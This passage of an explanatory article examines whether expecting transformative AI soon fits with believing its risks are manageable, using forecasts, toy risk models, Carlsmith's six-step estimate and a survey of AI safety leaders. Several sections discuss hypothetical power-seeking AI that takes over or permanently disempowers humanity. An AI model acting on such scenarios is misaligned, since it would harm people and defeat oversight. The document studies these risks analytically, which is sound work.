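# Short AI timelines and the belief that AI risk is manageable

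## The two beliefs and the ways they combine

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Many researchers, forecasters and company heads now expect AI powerful enough to transform the world within about ten years, and some expect it within one or two. Some of them think humanity can go ahead and handle the risks, while others think that building such systems soon, with anything like present methods, would probably end in disaster. How soon such AI will arrive and how dangerous it would be are separate questions.

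One exchange shows how far people can differ on danger while agreeing about timing. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can bring the risks of AI to precisely zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small." The next day, Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that "in order to get risk very small, many years of slowdown are required".

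Amodei and Lifland both expect very capable AI soon. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He saw a "very strong chance" of it in the next few years. Lifland's group expects even faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on such systems alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

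Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" (quoted by the Associated Press in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). Lifland doubts that a year or two is enough to learn, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe. He thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, because the slowdown he wants is much longer than the United States' lead over China. He takes Amodei to imply that an American slowdown would be enough, though Amodei does not say so outright and his plan includes coordination with China.

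### What the forecasts are about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, regardless of how it scores on tests.

None of these has a precise boundary. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on the largest risks to humanity, compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the air above it. Hikers planning from the valley find "inside the cloud" a useful idea, but once the haze thickens around them, they can't say exactly when they entered it. Ord thinks AI has already reached the haze. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best current systems count as AGI, and although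 Ord would set the bar higher, he agrees that the matter is debatable. For planning, he prefers to ask when AI will change civilisation. His rough markers are that AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

Takeoff is the period between AGI and either superintelligence or radical change in the physical world. It could be short if AI does the research that produces better AI, since each generation would speed up work on the next. It could be long if experiments, factories and institutions limit the speed of progress. Two people who expect AGI in the same year can therefore disagree widely about what will happen in the year after.

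Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. A misaligned system may cause unintended harm. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes this from a catastrophic event, which may affect a tenth of the world's population but leaves the survivors able to recover. The difference matters when comparing optimistic and alarmed views of AI risk. Amodei uses "the risks" to include terrorism with AI-designed weapons, the seizure of power by a government or company, and mass unemployment, as well as loss of control over AI. His critics often mean only extinction or takeover.

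### Why a timeline is a distribution

People usually state a timeline as a single year, but those who have thought about it hold a spread of probabilities over many years. The stated year is often the median, the point by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but he gives it a 10% chance of arriving by about 2029 and a 10% chance of taking more than a hundred years.

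Ord's probability distribution for when transformative AI will arrive is lopsided. Half of it falls in the dozen years before 2038, and the next 40% extends to the 2120s, so no single date conveys it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so he can truthfully say both that the world may change beyond recognition very soon and that a wait of ten to twenty years is likelier than a wait of only a few. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions, with the worried and the enthusiastic focusing on the early part because so much depends on it.

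Ord argues for a broad curve first because well-informed people have looked at the same evidence and reached medians decades apart. A narrow forecast implies that nearly everyone who disagrees with it is wrong. He adds that the experts' own curves are broad. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague of Lifland's and a leading proponent of short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 10th percentile was 2027 and his 90th was beyond 2050. Ord split that forecast by American presidential term, with 28% for the term then under way, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be planning for an outcome that Kokotajlo considered only 35% likely.

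Forecasters also revise their curves. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. By November, he and his colleagues gave estimates ranging from 35% to 65% for the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The main cause was a report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how good the estimate is. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that the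 systems manage much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts assume, and that the gap is widening. Because forecasts can shift by a year or more largely because of one partly secret report, there is some reason to keep the curve broad while still taking the early dates into account.

### Three meanings of "manageable"

"The risk is manageable" can mean that the risk is low, that feasible action would make it low, or that it is below the level the speaker is willing to accept. The third meaning is as much a judgement about what is worth risking as about AI.

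Suppose a technology minister believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if companies carry on as they are. She counts any risk under 2% as low. She also believes that strict licensing and a two-year delay would cut the risk to 1%, and that her government and its allies could bring both about. So she thinks the risk is not low now, but that feasible action can make it low. She still opposes going ahead, even with these measures, because she thinks it wrong to impose more than a 0.1% chance of death on people who never agreed to it, and 1% is ten times that limit. If she held the same beliefs about AI but would accept a 15% risk for the sake of the diseases it might cure, she would find today's 10% risk acceptable even without licensing or a delay.

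Anyone who says the risk is low also needs to say whether that estimate already includes the chance that the AI never comes. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that the milestone arrives in a stated period. Ord gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. If the conditional risk were 10%, a figure invented for illustration, the risk from AI arriving in those five years would be 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. Someone with the same conditional risk who was certain that the AI would arrive in that time would put the risk at 10%. Someone who doubts that AI will arrive soon can therefore call the near-term risk low while thinking the technology just as dangerous as an alarmed forecaster does.

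Amodei's claim that AI risk is manageable is mostly conditional on action. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. In a September 2026 interview reported in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he was asked how likely AI is to kill people. He said the chance of something going wrong was "very low" on the right path and could be above 10% on the wrong one. Someone who hears only the first half of that answer will think he considers the risk low. His requirements for the right path have also become stricter. In January he favoured limited rules, with stronger ones to follow if the evidence called for them. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, and by the end of November he was proposing that the law enforce this.

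Whether people consider AI risk manageable depends on what they think is feasible. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants one as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. People may agree entirely on what would make AI safe but disagree on whether any government or company will do it.

Few people in the dispute state a limit on the risk they would accept. Amodei implies that he has one when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no number. Continuing to work on AI does not prove that a person accepts the risk. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September, described colleagues who feel that their companies are trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. A researcher in that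 position may think the risk is far too high and still see no better option than to stay.

### Four combinations

A person can hold both beliefs, only one of them, or neither, which gives four positions. Any line between "soon" and "later" is arbitrary, but a median forecast about ten years away is a reasonable place to draw it.

Amodei believes that powerful AI is coming soon and that its risks are manageable, meaning that the right action can make them very small.

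Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, think it may come soon and that nobody can manage it with present methods. Bensinger and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades off. They expect that building it with anything like the field's current understanding would end in human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, deny that people can build superintelligence now and survive, but they say the situation is "not hopeless" because the world can still prevent anyone from building it.

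The psychologist Steven Pinker probably believes that superintelligence is far off, if it comes at all, and that AI is not especially dangerous. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes and disputes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. On that view, no single scale of intelligence runs from clever humans to an all-knowing machine. Alexander, a blogger who takes the danger seriously, replies that his argument needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, since further steps of that kind will at some point pass human intelligence. Pinker's classification is less certain than the others', because he gives no year in the passage and the account of his views comes from an opponent.

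Few people clearly hold the last position, that transformative AI is further off and its risks are not manageable. Ord comes closest, since his median of 2038 falls just outside the ten-year line and his definition of the milestone includes the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. But he also writes about how to make the transition go well, and he recommends books, new research fields and long careers as ways to help, which would make little sense if he thought no one could control the danger. He fits this position only in that he does not think the risk is low.

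Fifteen years ago, Ord's forecast would have counted as a short timeline. He cites the policy researcher Helen Toner on how the terms have shifted. Before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, a short timeline meant ten to twenty years, and people who held one usually argued that preparation would take a long time and should begin at once. A long timeline meant no sign of AGI for thirty years or more, and it went with the view that work on controlling advanced AI was premature. A person's timeline was therefore a fair guide to how worried they were.

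Then nearly everyone began to expect AGI sooner. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast fell from about fifty years away to about five within five years, and the combined forecasts in large surveys of AI researchers shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. Many people now considered to have "long" timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. AI enthusiasts talk about the world being transformed within a few years as readily as people who fear extinction do. By 2025 and 2026, many people with little fear of catastrophe expected AGI within about a decade. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra explains this combination by their belief that the world will change only slowly after AGI arrives.

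## What must be true for both beliefs to be right

Cotra's explanation, a slow transition after AGI, is only one way short timelines could be compatible with manageable risk. Working out how a timeline and a conditional risk combine helps to find the others.

### Short timelines do not by themselves make the risk high

The total risk a person assigns to transformative AI is a sum over the periods in which it might arrive. Each term is the chance that it arrives in that period multiplied by the risk if it does.

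Suppose Maria, a forecaster, thinks AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it arrives early, because there would be less time to prepare, and at 10% if it arrives late. Her total risk estimate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10%, or 15%. Then she sees evidence of faster progress and raises the chance of early arrival to 80%. Her total is now 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%, or 18%. A large change in her timeline has raised her risk estimate by three percentage points. Even if she became certain of early arrival, the total would be 20%.

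A person can expect transformative AI in three years and put the risk at 2% without contradiction, as long as they think the risk is about 2% if such AI arrives.

The sum does restrict how people can change their minds. Maria can't raise her probability of early arrival to 80% and keep her overall risk at 15% unless something else has changed. If she still puts the risk of late arrival at 10%, her figure for early arrival must have fallen from 20% to about 16%, and she should be able to say what good news lowered it. Without good news, people can shorten their timelines and keep the same overall risk estimate only if they think the conditional risk is the same whenever AI arrives. Someone whose timeline fell from fifty years to five, as the Metaculus average did, and whose risk estimate stayed the same should be able to give one of these two explanations.

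The same evidence that shortens someone's timeline can also give them reason to think AI risk is manageable. McAleese (2022) notes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that safety research on current methods is more likely to be relevant if transformative AI comes soon, since developers will probably still be using those methods.

### A model of the time available

Early arrival seems more dangerous mainly because it leaves less time for safety work. The simple model below uses invented numbers, so it isn't an estimate of the risk, but it shows which assumptions the risk depends on.

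Suppose that nobody yet has adequate safeguards for very capable AI, and that the chance of someone completing them is the same in every year until they are ready. If r is the rate at which this happens, the chance that the safeguards are still not ready after t years is e^(−rt). With r = 0.1, or slightly under a 10% chance of completion in any one year, the chance that they are still not ready is 61% after five years and 14% after twenty.

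If AI systems take over much of the safety research in the last two of the five years and raise r to 0.6, the exponent becomes 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5, and the chance that the safeguards are not ready falls from 61% to 22%. If developers then wait three more years while safety work continues at the faster rate, the chance falls to 4%.

Unready safeguards don't always lead to catastrophe, so the last step is to multiply by the chance that they do, which is either 50% or 10% in the table.

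| Time for safety work | Safeguards not ready | Risk if half of such failures are catastrophic | Risk if a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, no AI help | 61% | 30% | 6% |
| 20 years, no AI help | 14% | 7% | 1% |
| 5 years, AI help in the last two | 22% | 11% | 2% |
| 8 years, AI help in the last five | 4% | 2% | 0.4% |

The risk depends heavily on when AI starts to help. If AI speeds up safety work only in the last six months of the five years, the chance that safeguards won't be ready is still 47%. For five years to be as safe as twenty, the rate in the last two years would have to be 0.85, more than eight times the original. Someone who counts on AI to do the safety work must therefore believe that it will become very good at that work well before it becomes dangerous.

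The shape of the curve is also an assumption. In 2022, McAleese guessed that superintelligent AI built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, though he thought both figures were very uncertain. If the risk fell in a straight line, as he assumed, it would be 45% after five years and 30% after twenty. Both are high because the starting level matters more than the extra fifteen years of research.

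*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two countries racing to AGI, uses a curve more like the exponential one. The chance of aligned AGI rises quickly at first and then more slowly, from almost nothing with no safety research to near certainty with unlimited time. Reaching near certainty is an optimistic assumption. If current methods could never produce a safe superintelligence, the curve would level off lower, and extra years would help only if researchers used them to find other methods.

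Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the dangerous period itself, starting when AI can fully automate software engineering and ending when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard, meaning the chance per month of losing control of AI for good:

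hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of capability gains) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger of having a model in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, and its total depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard but gives safety knowledge time to grow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same hazard model, points out that delay lowers the risk only if the added safety knowledge reduces it by more than the extra months increase it.

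Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group. At full speed, the development period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then asks whether a regulator could guarantee that the hazard stays below about 5% a month and that development is delayed by no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that cap, so research would have to halve it almost six times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job 17.2 months, which fits into the 30 months available (18 months plus the year's delay). But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

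One policy that keeps them is to spend a year on safety research alone and then develop AI along the original full-speed path. Because computing power grows so fast, following that path a year later takes an eighth of the company's supply instead of half. Nearly all the rest can go to safety, though customers get nothing in the meantime. The risk comes to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan supposes.

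Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. Gan estimates that a month of it at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard, based on a guess by the AI Futures Project that strict outside assessment of each company's risk would cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a one-year pause at the start and calculates the productivity that would produce the same drop. The estimate therefore depends on one group's judgements, and gives little reason to think that a year would be enough.

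In Gan's main scenario, AI makes capability research ten times faster by the end of the period but does not make safety research more productive. Someone who expects AI to speed up both would get a lower risk from the same equations. But Gan assumes that giving safety research twenty times as much computing power would make it only 2.7 times as fast.

### Four premises that can join the two beliefs

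A person who expects transformative AI soon and thinks the risk is low, or can be made low, needs at least one of four premises.

**The problem is easy.** Current methods may already be nearly good enough, or safeguards may take only a few years of ordinary work. If r were 0.5 from the start, the chance that safeguards weren't ready after five years would be 8%.

**AI speeds up safety work.** This is the rise in r from 0.1 to 0.6.

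**There is more time than the date of AGI suggests.** Takeoff may be slow, so that years pass between AGI and anything able to overpower humanity. Or companies and governments may be able to slow development, which gives the three extra years in the model.

**Failure is seldom catastrophic.** Misaligned AI may do limited damage that people notice and correct. If only one failure in fifty led to catastrophe, even a 61% chance that safeguards are not ready would mean about a 1% risk of catastrophe.

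If all four premises are false, the risk is high, because safety work continues at its old slow pace, the dangerous systems arrive on schedule, and failure is usually catastrophic. But no single premise has to make the risk manageable by itself. Suppose r is 0.15 for three years and AI help then raises it to 0.4, developers gain one extra year, and 30% of failures are catastrophic. Each of these assumptions is fairly modest, and together they bring the risk to about 6%.

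Amodei relies mainly on faster safety work and extra time. According to Gan, he argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Lifland also relies on extra time, but much more of it. For Yudkowsky and Soares, extra time means nobody builds superintelligence at all.

A person who calls the risk manageable only because they are willing to accept it doesn't need any of the premises. For example, someone willing to take a 30% chance of catastrophe could accept the first row of the table as it stands.

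### Carlsmith's estimate in six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) broke the danger into steps instead of starting with the time available. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The report is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people.

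| What happens by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% |
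| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Only the first row explicitly includes the date of arrival. Changing its 65% to 100%, which means complete certainty that such systems are coming, raises the product only from 5% to 8% if the other rows stay the same. The difference is small because most of Carlsmith's optimism is in the later rows. He gave a 60% chance that building safe systems would not be much harder than building unsafe ones, and a 60% chance that humanity would recover even after a trillion dollars of damage.

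But Carlsmith's other estimates also depend on timing. When he explained the 40% for the third step, he remarked that fifty years is a long time to make progress. A person who expects such systems by 2030 can't use that figure unchanged. If they raised the third step to 60%, the fourth to 75% and the fifth to 50%, all invented figures, the risk would be 17%.

Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had last been thinking about. He also treated the product as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without every step being true.

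One of his worries was that people who go through a list like this forget to update on the earlier steps. By the fifth step they should be imagining a world in which alignment proved hard and AI has already done enormous damage, and such a world is probably bad at handling AI in general. Suppose there are three steps. Half of all possible worlds are competent and have a 20% chance of failing each step, while the other half are incompetent and have an 80% chance. The average chance of failing each step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. The true chance of failing all three is 26%, because almost all the triple failures happen in the incompetent worlds.

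In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk*, Lifland argued that the report asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when it should ask how humanity could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. He thought this framing pushes readers towards low estimates of the risk. The effect can be large. If a catastrophe needs three failures in a row and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 12.5%. If safety needs three successes and each has an 80% chance, the risk is 49%, even though each step is more likely to go well.

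The model of unready safeguards assumes Lifland's framing without arguing for it. It starts from a world that isn't safe, and the outcome depends on whether people finish the safeguards in time. This is partly why its first row looks so much worse than Carlsmith's 5%. Neither framing is wrong, and a person whose answer changes greatly between them probably doesn't have a settled view.

### When safety and capability speed up together

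The calculations so far treat the rate of safety progress and the arrival date as independent, but the same things may drive both. AI that automates safety research will probably automate capability research too. Suppose AI help raises r from 0.1 to 0.6 after three years, as before, but also compresses the remaining two years of capability progress into four months. The exponent is then 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the chance that safeguards aren't ready is 61%, the same as with no AI help. The chance depends on how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capability research.

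Both the arrival date and r are uncertain. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in twenty, and r is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The table gives the chance that safeguards are not ready when AI arrives.

| Link between the two | AI in 5 years | AI in 20 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 21% | 42% |
| Early AI comes with fast safety progress | 47% | 37% | 42% |
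| Early AI comes with slow safety progress | 78% | 5% | 41% |

If early AI comes with fast safety progress, a person who learns that AI is five years away should raise their estimate of the total risk from 42% to 47%. If it comes with slow safety progress, they should raise it from 41% to 78%. Two people can therefore start with nearly the same estimate, see the same evidence of faster AI progress, and reasonably react very differently.

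There are arguments for both kinds of link. Better models can help with safety research and give researchers something closer to the dangerous systems to experiment on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for the bad link, using a later toy model of Carlsmith's that compares the range of AI systems people can handle safely with the most capable systems they have. Much safety research consists of testing current models for dangerous behaviour or misaligned aims. Developers who race spend fewer months with each generation of models, so they have learned less when they reach a given level of capability. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety.

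The argument that short timelines make AI risk harder to manage is strongest for safety work that needs calendar time. If AI systems can do years of research in a month, a short gap between generations matters less. The argument also depends on why someone expects AI soon. A race between companies and countries is a reason to expect neglected safety work, but AGI turning out to be simpler to build than most people thought is not.

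These links also make conditional risk a poor guide to what a delay would achieve. In the last row of the table, there is a 5% chance that safeguards aren't ready if AI takes twenty years, but that is partly because safety progress is fast in those worlds. If a government delayed AI from year five to year twenty in a world with slow safety progress, the chance that safeguards aren't ready would fall from 78% to 37%, not to 5%.

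### Three mistakes in comparing beliefs

**Using "AGI" in two senses.** Anyone who claims to hold both beliefs should be able to state them about the same system. Someone who says that AGI will arrive by 2028 and poses little risk may mean a system that can do most office work but couldn't overpower humanity, while an alarmed listener hears a claim about superintelligence. *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*, a forum post from 2022, could easily be misunderstood in this way. It predicted that companies would build capable general models over the next decade and turn them into mostly autonomous tools for particular tasks. The author wasn't worried about an existential risk in the next ten to twenty years, because this path didn't seem to need sophisticated and potentially dangerous agents, but accepted that the tools might eventually be dangerous. The post therefore combines a short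 timeline with low risk if AGI means the tools, but its timeline is longer if AGI means the agents, and it doesn't say whether people could manage them.

Comparing people's estimates of AI risk by 2100 can mislead if you don't also ask about their timelines. Suppose two people both put the risk at 20% if transformative AI arrives this century. One is 95% sure that it will arrive and the other gives it 40%. Their estimates of the risk by 2100 are then 19% and 8%, though they think AI equally dangerous.

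Careful writers also compare estimates that rest on different assumptions. Gan remarks that others put the risk below the AI Futures Project's 75%, and mentions a forecasting group's 25% for an AI takeover by 2100. But the 75% assumes that AI is already automating its own development at full speed, while the 25% also allows for AI that arrives after 2100 or never. McAleese lists a 2014 survey's 18% chance of catastrophe from human-level AI next to Ord's 10% for the whole of this century. As McAleese notes, Ord also assumes that humanity will make a serious effort to reduce the danger, so his figure is a poor guide to what would happen if nobody did.

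Even the date in a risk estimate can mean either when a catastrophe happens or when it becomes too late to prevent. In the comments on the optimistic post, two people tried to set up a bet about how many AI safety researchers would put the risk within ten years at 10% or more. One wanted to count worlds in which fewer than a thousand humans were alive by 2032. The other preferred to count worlds in which it was too late by 2032 to prevent that loss, even if it hadn't happened yet. The same person could consistently give these two events very different probabilities.

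A correlation between people's timelines and their risk estimates doesn't show how any one person thinks the risk depends on when AI arrives. Suppose Anna gives early AI an 80% chance and puts the risk at 10% if it is early and 5% if it is late. Ben gives early AI a 20% chance and puts the risk at 40% if it is early and 20% if it is late. Anna's total risk is 9% and Ben's is 24%, so the person with the shorter timeline has the lower risk estimate, although both think early arrival doubles the danger. People who are generally alarmed about AI may instead have both shorter timelines and higher risk estimates, even if none of them thinks the date affects the risk. One survey found a correlation between timelines and risk among AI safety leaders, but that correlation can't show how any one of them would react to news that AI was coming sooner.

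The way to find out is to ask people for their conditional risk, as happened in the same forum discussion. One commenter had said they basically agreed with the post. Another was surprised and asked for their probability of an existential catastrophe if transformative AI arrived within ten years, giving about 25% as their own. The first commenter replied with "maybe" 20%. Both said their answer was higher than their overall estimate of the risk, and the first commenter added that they definitely didn't think ten-year timelines were safer than longer ones. They had agreed with the post because they took it to mean that transformative AI was more than ten years away. A reader who saw only that agreement could have wrongly concluded that they thought AI arriving within ten years would be fairly safe.

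## Surveys that ask the same people about timing and risk

Surveys rarely ask people how dangerous AI would be if it arrived by a given year. They usually ask when AGI will come and, separately, how likely a catastrophe is, and report an average for each. Those averages don't show how many people both expect AGI soon and think the risk is manageable. If half of a group expects AGI within ten years and half thinks the risk is low, the two halves could be the same people or have nobody in common. Finding out requires the correlation between the answers or a table that crosses them, and few surveys publish either.

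### AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for people who lead work on the largest risks to humanity, asked their guests about AI timelines and AI risk. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published.

The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The median guest gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

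People who gave earlier AGI dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the two were only weakly related, with a correlation of −0.25. Differences in dates account for about 6% of the variance in the risk estimates (the square of −0.25 is about 0.06). The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points, and if you used each person's AGI date to predict their estimate, your typical error would still be about 23.4 points.

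Even this weak link could be due to who happened to answer. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to +0.01, so dates could account for anywhere from almost none of the variance to nearly a quarter of it. The calculation also treats the 59 as a random sample of some larger group, which they weren't.

The published figures imply that at least 14 of the 59 guests both expected AGI by 2035 and put the risk at or below the group's median of 25%. Forty-three expected AGI by then, and at least 30 put the risk at 25% or less. If the two answers were unrelated, about 22 guests would have given both. But a 25% risk is hardly low, and no guest put it below 5%, so none thought the risk was low by the standard of the technology minister in the earlier example, who drew the line at 2%. Any guests who consider the risk manageable must mean that feasible action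 could reduce it or that they would accept it as it stands, and the survey didn't ask about either.

Some of the scatter in the risk estimates probably arises because respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. People with the same expectations could therefore have given very different numbers, which would weaken any correlation between AGI dates and risk estimates. The AGI dates have a similar but smaller problem because the question included physical work, and more than a tenth of jobs need hands or a body. One guest would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only work done on a computer.

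The organisers also asked where the community should direct more or less effort, on a scale from −2 to +2. The clearest preference was for more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This averaged +0.78, with 43 of the 59 wanting more or much more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Guests who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards less.

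The split may mean that people with later dates expect ordinary research to solve alignment in the time available, though the question was too vague to establish that. A commenter pointed out that some guests may have divided a fixed budget between risks, while others voted for more of everything.

Guests also chose up to three fields that they thought most needed significant extra resources. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. These answers suggest that many guests think institutions can reduce the risk and that work on institutions is most short of resources. In memos for the meeting, guests disagreed about how well alignment is going and whether getting AI to do alignment research is a real strategy or only a hope. Someone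 who considers it a real strategy can expect AGI in 2033 and still think there is enough time.

### How the choice of respondents changes the answer

When the results appeared, a critic objected that the organisers had invited people largely from one circle of organisations with similar views, which the critic guessed represents about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Prominent members of this circle had also written widely read memos arguing for more attention to human takeover, so the answers might partly have reflected the organisers' own reading list. An organiser agreed that the guests came from a particular circle but thought the memos mattered less, because many guests probably answered before reading them.

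Another commenter listed schools of thought outside that circle that also worry about extinction, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, and people at Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing. With 59 people, the correlation is sensitive to a handful of invitations. More guests who think like Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect short timelines and very high risk, would have made it stronger, while more who think like Amodei would have made it weaker.

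Selection can also hide a link or create one. In a hypothetical group of 400 researchers, 100 hold each of four views: AI will arrive soon and be dangerous, soon and be manageable, later and be dangerous, or later and be manageable. If everyone except the 100 in the last category attends a meeting on AI danger, half of the attendees who expect AI soon will think it is dangerous, as will all of those who expect it later. A survey of the attendees would find that people with later timelines are more likely to think AI is dangerous, even though timelines and views of risk are unrelated in the full group.

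The February survey found the opposite link, that people with short timelines tended to see more danger. If its guests were selected at all like those on the imaginary guest list, this tendency is probably stronger among AI researchers in general than among the 59 respondents. Some filtering of this kind seems likely. People who think AGI is very distant have little reason to make a career of AI safety, and those who worry mainly about the harms of present AI often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend a summit on existential security.

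Risk estimates can differ greatly between groups of respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard discussion that used a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. The audience's median, before anybody had spoken, was in the 40% to 60% range. The audience had chosen to come, which probably explains much of the gap, but the wording also differed slightly, the Harvard form offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

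Dates also vary with the sample. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on the panel expected AGI by 2050, 17 years later than the summit's guests did. The panel's definition of AGI was limited to mainly non-physical work.

A group selected for concern about AI can also forecast well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the typical participant in one forecasting survey as a junior AI professional who expects human-level AI by 2040 and thinks it might have terrible consequences. The median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research and development. This accuracy is some reason to take the participants' views on the pace of AI seriously, but one year of test scores can't establish whether their fears about its consequences are justified.

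### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

Some people who think the risk is low may have a different kind of system in mind. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or working experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of whom were academics. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

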